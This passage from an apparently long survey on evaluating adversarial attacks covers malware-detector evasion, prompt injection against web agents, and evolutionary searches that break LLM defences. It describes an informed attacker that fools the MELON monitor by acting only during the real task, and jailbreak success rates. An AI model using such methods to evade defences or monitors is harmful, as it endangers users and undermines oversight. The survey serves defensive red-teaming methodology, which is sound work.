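| After one repair | 100 of 100 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| After both repairs | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 32 of 50 |
| ADE | 100 of 100 | 20 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| DroidBreaker | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 |

(The paper's text gives 38 instead of 32 for the repaired attack.) The repairs changed the edits but not the search, so the result is direct evidence that a search can fail because its edits are invalid.

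Side effects were large as well. The repaired attack changed about 914 components of an app on average, and DroidBreaker changed about 9.

DroidBreaker's black-box search is an ordinary genetic algorithm that mutates and combines lists of edits. It works well because it uses knowledge of Android. For example, it first identifies the parts of an app that most affect the detector, which in one test cut the number of components to search from 14,418 to 3,080. The search evaded the detector about 70% of the time within ten queries with this step, and did much worse without it.

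Other malware researchers divide the work in the same way. *REPLICANT* (2026) starts with code fragments that come from harmless apps and have known effects on the features. Choosing among them is then a general reinforcement-learning problem. In *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* (2026), a reinforcement-learning attacker chooses from a fixed set of changes that preserve what a Windows program does.

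Strict rules can also leave no successful attack to find. *Phantomware* (2026) argues that a detector might correctly flag every working variant of a piece of malware, so no search can guarantee success against every detector. This is true, but the argument also holds for a detector that flags every file, so it doesn't show how often a useful detector catches every working variant.

Researchers disagree about how strictly to limit the changes an attack can make to an app. Pierazzi and colleagues criticise earlier attacks that add permissions the app never uses, because a simple clean-up step could remove those permissions. Scano and colleagues reply that no machine-learning malware detector does this clean-up, and that finding unused code reliably is hard. A tester can settle the question for a particular target by checking whether it cleans up files before classifying them.

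### Steps between input and harm

An attack that needs four steps, each with an 80% chance of success once the previous one has succeeded, works about 41% of the time. A search may also get no useful signal from an attempt that fails at an early step. Consistent with this, the trained attacker in *PISmith* did far better on a test with a single decision than in AgentDojo, though the tests also differed in other ways.

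Extra steps can also help the attacker. Li and colleagues tried to make web agents enter a user's credit card details on a fake shopping site. The attack worked in all 10 trials when the agent found the attacker's post on Reddit, followed a link to the site and carried out the instructions there. When the researchers gave the agent the link directly, the attack failed in all 10 trials, apparently because the link no longer came from a site the agent treated as trustworthy.

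This comparison changes only the route, so it is causal evidence that the route matters. The samples are small, though. An attack with a true success rate of 26% would still fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time. The agents are also from early 2025.

A tester should try the whole chain as well as each step. Here, starting at the fake site would have made the agent look safe, although the full attack worked every time. Testing the steps separately still helps show where a failed attack stops.

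### Checking success

When a judge has a fixed error rate, its "success" verdicts become less reliable as the target gets harder to break. Suppose the judge catches every real success and wrongly marks 5% of failed attacks as successful. If half of all attacks work, about 95% of the attacks it marks as successful are real successes, but that share falls to about 29% if only 2% of attacks work.

Chang and colleagues' refusal classifier gave an average non-refusal rate of 52.8%, but after checking a sample by hand, they estimated the true rate at 27.8%. Their comparison between models held up better, since hand labels on four of the models still showed more agreement within a training run than between runs, though the difference was somewhat smaller than with the classifier's labels. A classifier can therefore be good enough to compare targets even when it is too inaccurate to estimate how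 often they fail.

Angell and colleagues found that weaker judges made transfer look more common than it was, because they often counted harmless replies as jailbreaks.

Testers can check results more reliably with software, but only if the test is thorough enough. AdvDroidZero, an earlier black-box attack on Android detectors, got 84% of apps past Drebin. Scano and colleagues estimate that this rate falls to 48% when the apps must also keep their original behaviour, and that DroidBreaker's falls from 94% to 86%. Both estimates are approximate because they apply one average to all detectors.

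### The attacker's capability

The choice of attacker model can determine the result, as it did for universal TAP when Hofer and colleagues replaced GPT-5-mini with GPT-5. The swap is evidence that changing the attacker caused the difference, but it can't separate the effect of ability from that of refusals, because the two models differ both in ability and in how often they refuse to help.

Panfilov and colleagues removed refusals from their attacker models, which makes capability a more likely explanation for their results. An attacker's average success across all targets rose almost linearly with its exam score. Success was more closely related to scores in subjects such as psychology than to scores in science and engineering, perhaps because these attacks rely on persuasion. The evidence is still correlational, and better models differ from weaker ones in many ways.

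The relationship makes useful predictions. A curve fitted to Qwen2.5 targets also matched the results for closed reasoning models left out of the fit. Reaching the same success rate against the newer Llama 3 models took a stronger attacker, so a tester should use a curve from a similar model family where one exists.

Panfilov and colleagues also use their typical curve to forecast how often human attackers will succeed, assuming that a human attacker would score 89.8% on the exam. Against a target that scores 95%, the curve gives a success rate of about 11% within 25 tries. I would not rely much on that number.

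Small changes in the exam score matter more near the top of the scale, where going from 90% to 95% counts for as much as going from 50% to 68%. People also learn from one attack to the next and share tricks, which an exam score doesn't measure.

The relationship also fails when an attacker is trained, because training can make a small model much better at attacking without raising its exam score. Panfilov and colleagues note that attackers trained against one target often transfer poorly to newer ones. The pilot in the table covers some of these gaps by comparing attackers on the same 20 goals. If a stronger attacker succeeds on many more of them, the weaker one had not reached the target's limit.

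### A voice assistant and a malware detector

Suppose a tester has a harness that runs TAP against chatbots and wants to use it on two new targets. The first is a phone company's voice assistant, built on an open model that handles both speech and text. The attacker is a caller who wants to move someone else's number to a new SIM card without passing the identity check. The second is an Android malware detector that uses a list of features, as Drebin does, and returns only a verdict. The attacker wants a malicious app to pass the detector and still work.

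| Property | Voice assistant | Malware detector |
|---|---|---|
| Shared language model | Yes, and the public version is a close surrogate | No |
| Graded feedback | Spoken replies, which a judge can score | None, unless the developer exposes the probability |
| Validity rules | Loose, but the words must survive being read aloud | Strict |
| Steps to harm | Several: understand the caller, skip the check, change the account | One to get a verdict, then the app must run |
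| Success check | Reliable: look at the account | Reliable but slow: run both versions of the app and compare them |
| Attacker's capability | Compare exam scores | No exam score to compare; depends on the edits available |

The six properties suggest that TAP should work on the assistant with modest changes, but that the prose it generates will not affect the detector. The next table shows what the tester could keep.

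| Part of the harness | Voice assistant | Malware detector |
|---|---|---|
| Connection | Add text-to-speech and transcribe the replies | Replace with file uploads |
| Attack writer | Keep, but avoid code and symbols | Replace with tested edits to apps |
| Search loop | Keep | Keep the loop, but choose among edits |
| Score | Keep the judge and add the tools the assistant used | Replace with the probability, or a count of several detectors |
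| Success check | Replace with the account record | Replace with the verdict and a behaviour test |
| Budget | Keep, counting calls | Keep, counting queries and testing time |

The prediction for the assistant depends on its model handling speech much as it handles text. The divergence bound gives a guarantee only when the model's representations of speech and text are very close, and text jailbreaks converted to speech worked poorly on InteractiveOmni. Before relying on TAP, the tester should therefore try a few dozen known jailbreaks in both text and speech. The tester should also run some searches directly in speech.

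For the detector, the tester would spend most of their effort on the edits and the behaviour test, which were the weak parts of the earlier Android attacks. That would change if the detector used a language model to read the app's code. A comment written to persuade that model might then get the app past the detector, and the tester could reuse the original attack writer.

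## What a failed attack search says about safety

When a harness finds no working attack, the target may be safe or the harness may be weak. How far the result should reassure a tester depends on how often the harness finds a weakness that is really there. Call that share s, and let π be the chance, before the test, that the target has a weakness. After a failed search, the chance that it has one is

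π(1 − s) / (π(1 − s) + 1 − π)

Suppose π, the estimated chance before the search that the system has a weakness, is 50%. If the harness finds 90% of weaknesses, a failed search lowers that chance to about 9%. If it finds 10%, a failed search lowers the chance only to about 47%.

Testers rarely know s. Researchers who tested defences for image classifiers repeatedly found that it was much lower than they had assumed.

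### Defences that hid the gradient

Most attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient, so a defence can stop them by making the gradient useless, even if the classifier remains as easy to fool. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference, all presented as able to withstand an attacker with full access. Seven relied on spoiling the gradient, and the researchers broke six of these completely and the seventh partly.

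They needed a different repair for each cause:

- Some defences passed the picture through a step with no usable gradient, such as rounding the pixel values. The attack ran that step normally but calculated the gradient as if the step had left the picture unchanged.
- Some changed the picture or the network at random. The attack averaged the gradient over many random draws.
- Some used such a long chain of calculations that the gradient shrank to nothing or exploded. The attack searched over a different set of variables, which avoided the chain.

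Athalye and colleagues also listed five signs that an attack is failing for the wrong reason. Four are that a single large step works better than many small ones, an attack that doesn't use gradients beats one that does, random guessing finds successful changes that a gradient-based attack missed, and allowing larger changes to the picture doesn't help. The fifth is that the attack sometimes fails even with no limit on the changes, when it could replace the picture with another one.

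Other researchers began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the list of signs can't prove this because it doesn't cover every way of hiding a gradient. Athalye and colleagues had already warned of this.

### AutoAttack and its limits

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks with fixed settings. Three use gradients, and the fourth is a random search that doesn't. AutoAttack counts a picture as broken if any of the four succeeds. The paper measured robust accuracy, the share of pictures that a classifier still labels correctly under attack. For 48 of the 49 models with no random components, AutoAttack gave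 a lower figure than the model's original paper. For 13 of them, the difference was more than 10 percentage points.

Using several attacks mattered a lot. On one defended model, the first attack left accuracy at 89% and the second reduced it to zero.

Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences. The k-Winners-Take-All defence illustrates why a defence may need further tests. It keeps only the largest values in each layer of the network, so the output jumps erratically when the picture changes slightly. The table shows how its accuracy fell under successively better attacks.

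| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| The defence's own evaluation | 52.4% |
| AutoAttack | 18.5% |
| AutoAttack's random search, with 30 starts instead of one | 7.4% |
| A gradient averaged over 20,000 random changes to the picture | 0.16% |

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020), published a month before AutoAttack, used a slightly different set-up. It covers 13 defences, nearly all of which came with some attempt at an adaptive attack, and the researchers got past every defence.

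Tramèr and colleagues used only known techniques, but no single attack would have worked on all 13 defences. One defence, for example, added random noise to a picture and flagged it if the classifier's scores changed too much. Standard attacks produce pictures that the classifier either labels with unusually high confidence or nearly assigns to another class, and the defence could detect both kinds. The team instead made the scores match those of an ordinary picture from another class, and the defence detected none of the attacks.

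"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" (2020) concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. That now looks too strong, since AI agents can write new attack algorithms and break some published defences without human help.

### Why images were easier to standardise

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) is a public ranking of image classifiers based on AutoAttack. It is reliable because it narrows the problem. In one of its main tests, the attacker may change each colour value by at most 8 levels out of 255 and succeeds if the classifier gives the wrong label, so no judge has to interpret the result.

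RobustBench also accepts only classifiers that have usable gradients, always give the same output for the same input, and don't run an optimisation before answering. Croce and colleagues knew of no standard attack that worked reliably on classifiers that don't meet these conditions. Even for classifiers that do, AutoAttack prints a warning if its random search lowers accuracy by over 0.2 points more than its gradient attacks did. A tester who sees the warning should try an attack designed for that model.

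A precise threat model can still be unrealistic. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that even simple detectors would spot AutoAttack's changes of this standard size almost every time, so the attacks would rarely succeed in practice.

For language models, it's harder to agree on a test. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight and colleagues, 2025) points out that a violent scene may be fine in a tool for novelists and unacceptable in a maths tutor for children. The tester also has to choose a threat model for each product. Even after these choices, the gradient may help little, as happened when Hofer and colleagues attacked agents.

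### Twelve defences for language models

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported attacks on 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Some used special prompts, some trained the model on known attacks, and others put a filter around the model or ran a check that the attacker wasn't supposed to know about. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

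The table shows results for seven of the defences on 80 AgentDojo scenarios. The fixed attack is AgentDojo's standard template, and the search is the evolutionary one, with up to 800 queries.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
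| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

(The Protect AI figures leave out some attacker goals that the filter made impossible.)

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence. Any defence tested only with that attack on that model would therefore have got a perfect score, whether or not the defence did anything.

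Some defences seemed to help a little on GPT-5 Mini, where Spotlighting lowered the search's success rate from 75% to 47%. Each scenario got only one search, so part of that drop may be chance. Nasr and colleagues think more searches per scenario would raise the rate again. PIGuard held up best on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but with it on, the agent completed only 39% of its users' ordinary tasks, down from 74%.

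### An informed attacker and a crowd of people

MELON runs the agent twice. In the second run, it replaces the user's request with a request to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from a planted instruction, so MELON raises an alarm.

On the open model Llama-3.3-70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker model had no description of how the MELON defence works. When Nasr and colleagues gave it a full description, it soon found injections that told the agent to act during the real task and to do nothing suspicious when summarising, and the success rate rose to 95%. The first search had missed nearly a fifth of the scenarios because the attacker lacked information available in the MELON paper.

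The second comparison used 29 scenarios that both the search and the participants in the human competition had attacked. The search broke 20 of them (69%), while the human participants together broke all 29. In this test, then, all nine scenarios that the search failed to break were still vulnerable.

The 69% comes from running the search once on each scenario, with no restarts, while the 100% combines the attempts of many people, possibly hundreds on a given scenario. The gap therefore doesn't show how the search compares with one person. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them broke 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. People also spent more effort on some scenarios than on others. For a developer, though, the comparison with a crowd is more relevant, because a public product faces many attackers and only one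 of them has to succeed.

### What zero successes can establish

Anthropic's July browser tests had 129 environments. Suppose an attacker had failed in all of them. If the scenarios are independent and a share q of all such scenarios can be broken by this attacker, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − q)^129. Setting that to 5% gives

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/129) ≈ 2.3%

The 95% upper bound on the true share is 2.3%. If the share were higher, a clean result would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring. Dividing 3 by the number of scenarios, a common shortcut, gives the same answer.

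The bound covers this attacker, with this budget, on scenarios like those in the sample. Each of those conditions can fail.

The scenarios may not be independent. If the 129 were variations on 20 basic situations, and all variations of a situation always gave the same result, the tester would have only 20 independent results, and the bound would rise to 14%.

Running more tries per scenario makes the attacker more likely to break a weak scenario in the sample, but it gives no information about weak scenarios outside the sample. Ten failed tries in each environment make 1,290 failures, which would give an upper bound of 0.23% on the attack success rate per try only if all the tries were independent, and successful attacks tend to cluster in a few scenarios.

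The harness may also miss weaknesses that a better attacker would find. If q is now the share of scenarios that the better attacker could break, and s is the share of those that the harness also breaks, the 2.3% limits only q × s. If s is 69%, as in the comparison with the human crowd, the upper bound on q is 3.3%. If s is 4%, the bound is 57%. The 69% comes from one search on one set of targets, so a tester can't assume it holds for other searches or targets.

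The calculation also assumes that the developer didn't prepare for these particular scenarios. A developer who keeps adjusting the target until the test finds nothing has fitted the target to the test, and needs new scenarios for the calculation to be valid.

Even a sound bound of 2.3% is an average. Real attackers choose where to attack, and they will look for the weak 2%.

### Testing the harness

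The most direct way to estimate s is to plant a weakness and see whether the harness finds it. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, worked out how to do this for image classifiers:

1. Take a picture and generate two groups of altered copies, one with small random changes and one with the largest changes the attacker may make.
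2. Keep the defended network except for its last layer, and train a new last layer that separates the two groups perfectly.
3. Run the original attack on the modified network, starting from the unaltered picture. Every copy with the largest changes now counts as a successful attack, so at least one certainly exists.

Zimmermann and colleagues checked the published evaluations of 13 defences by planting a weakness and requiring the attack to find it at least 95% of the time. Eleven evaluations failed. In one, the attack found the planted weakness in only 4% of cases, because a mistake in the code let parts of the network keep changing during the attack. After the researchers corrected the mistake and allowed more steps, the attack found every planted weakness and cut the real defence's accuracy from 60% to 1% or less.

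Two flawed evaluations passed the test, so passing doesn't prove that a harness is good. In one, the attack itself worked, but the harness gave it the classifier's own labels instead of the correct ones, so the attack sometimes corrected the classifier's mistakes. The modified network makes no mistakes, so the test couldn't expose the problem. In the other, the planted weakness was so easy to find that random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with a hard version of the test, making it easier until the attack nearly always succeeds, and then checking that random guessing does much worse.

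A tester of language models could do something similar by training a copy of the agent to obey one kind of planted instruction, such as instructions that look like steps in filling out a form. A secret password would be a poor trigger, because nothing in the agent's replies would guide a search towards it. If the harness found the weakness, that would show only that it can find weaknesses of that kind.

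A simpler check is to run the harness on a model known to be vulnerable, such as an older version or the same model with its defence switched off. AgentDojo's fixed attack fails this check on GPT-5 Mini. It scored zero against the undefended model, while the search reached 75%.

A larger budget can also expose a weak search, though starting several new searches may find more than running one for longer. Against k-Winners-Take-All, for example, going from one start to 30 cut accuracy from 18.5% to 7.4%. If the number of broken scenarios is still rising when the budget runs out, the search has not shown that the remaining scenarios are safe.

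Human attackers are also a useful check. Nasr and colleagues recommend that companies tell these attackers exactly which defences are in place. They also advise researchers who propose a defence to spend some time trying to break it by hand, since those researchers are often best placed to know where it is weak.

The judge's reported successes and failures both need checking. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) reports the red-team study that included the h4rm3l tests on Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. A quick judge flagged possible successes during each search, and a panel of five models from different companies then reviewed them. An attack counted only if at least four of the five agreed that it had succeeded. The panel upheld between 15.5% and 93.8% of the flagged attacks, depending on the combination of method and target.

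The panel saw only the replies that the first judge had flagged, so it couldn't recover any successes that judge missed. A small manual check of the rest couldn't rule out many missed successes. PAP, the persuasion method, produced 33 confirmed successes against Fable 5 in 7,826 attempts. If someone read 100 of the unflagged replies and found none harmful, the upper bound on the missed share would still be about 3%, or some 230 replies, which is seven times the confirmed count.

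Reviewers have to read each reply to the end, because a reply that begins with a refusal or a warning can still supply the harmful material. This happened in about a fifth of the confirmed successes in a small manual sample.

### What a general harness is good for

Despite these problems, Franco's study also makes a good case for general harnesses. The software sent the same 7,826 harmful requests, in 55 categories, to each model. The attacker was an open model running on local hardware, no expert wrote any of the attacks, and the campaign took days. TAP, the strongest method, produced confirmed successes on 8.5% of the requests to Opus 4.8 and 5.0% of those to Fable 5.

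Because these searches cover 55 categories, a developer can use the results to decide where to send specialists. Across TAP and PAP, attacks requesting software exploits succeeded 21.9% of the time on Opus 4.8 and never on either Fable model. Fable 5.1 was weakest on psychological manipulation, where 45.6% of attacks succeeded. A team of experts would need a long time to cover that many categories well enough to find such differences.

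Repeating the same test on a new version can also reveal that it is more vulnerable than the last, which a developer would miss by assuming it was at least as safe. When Franco added Fable 5.1 in a later round, PAP's success rate was 7.63%, up from 0.42% on Fable 5.

But Franco used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1, so some of the increase may come from a better attacker. That probably doesn't explain all of it, since TAP's success rate on child-safety requests fell from 10.2% to 5.5% over the same period, and a stronger attacker shouldn't make a model look safer. Running the newer attacker on Fable 5 would answer the question, but Franco notes that nobody has done it. Comparisons of versions over time should either keep the old attacker or also run the new one on the old target, as Anthropic did when it used two versions of Shade on the same models.

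Fable 5's low attack success rates also depend partly on how often it returned an empty reply. It did so on 44% of the TAP and PAP attempts, compared with 24% for Fable 5.1 and 9% for Opus 4.8. Among TAP attempts that got an answer, the success rates were much closer, at 9.7% for Fable 5, 10.1% for Opus 4.8 and 12.1% for Fable 5.1. Franco treats the empty replies as refusals. A harness should record why each reply is empty, because the final count doesn't distinguish a filtered reply from a failed connection.

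The number of attempts is a poor guide to how thorough a test was. In the study, h4rm3l made six times as many attempts on Fable 5 as TAP did, but produced only 17 confirmed successes compared with TAP's 393. A report that led with the number of failed attacks would be far more reassuring than it should be.

A general harness can also be expensive to run. Franco gave up on running PAIR against Fable 5.1 because of the cost. A software fault stopped the PAIR run on Fable 5 after 27 of the 55 categories.

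### What to report with a failed search

Wang and colleagues want testers to begin with the rules for a particular product, so that it's clear in advance what counts as a failure. They recommend testing each safeguard separately as well as in combination, because a strong filter can hide the fact that the model would fail without it. The attacker's powers should also be realistic. Outsiders using a closed service can't send unlimited suspicious requests, while anyone with a model's weights can retrain it, which usually removes its refusals.

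A developer who follows this advice and also tests the harness could report, for example, that an attacker who knew the defence broke 90 of 100 scenarios with the defence off and none with it on, using the same budget. That is much better evidence than the zero alone, because it shows that the attacker could break these scenarios when they were undefended. The result doesn't rule out an attack that works only against the defended version, such as one that exploits the filter itself.

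For some defences, the design gives a reason to expect the search to fail. Nasr and colleagues did not test systems such as CaMeL, in which the agent plans its actions before it reads any untrusted text. In most of their scenarios, a planted instruction couldn't have changed the plan, so the attack would have failed. This argument doesn't depend on the attacker's skill, but it covers only tasks that the agent can plan in advance. If an agent has to read an email to find out what to do next, the email can still affect the plan. Nasr and colleagues suggest testing these systems on such tasks.
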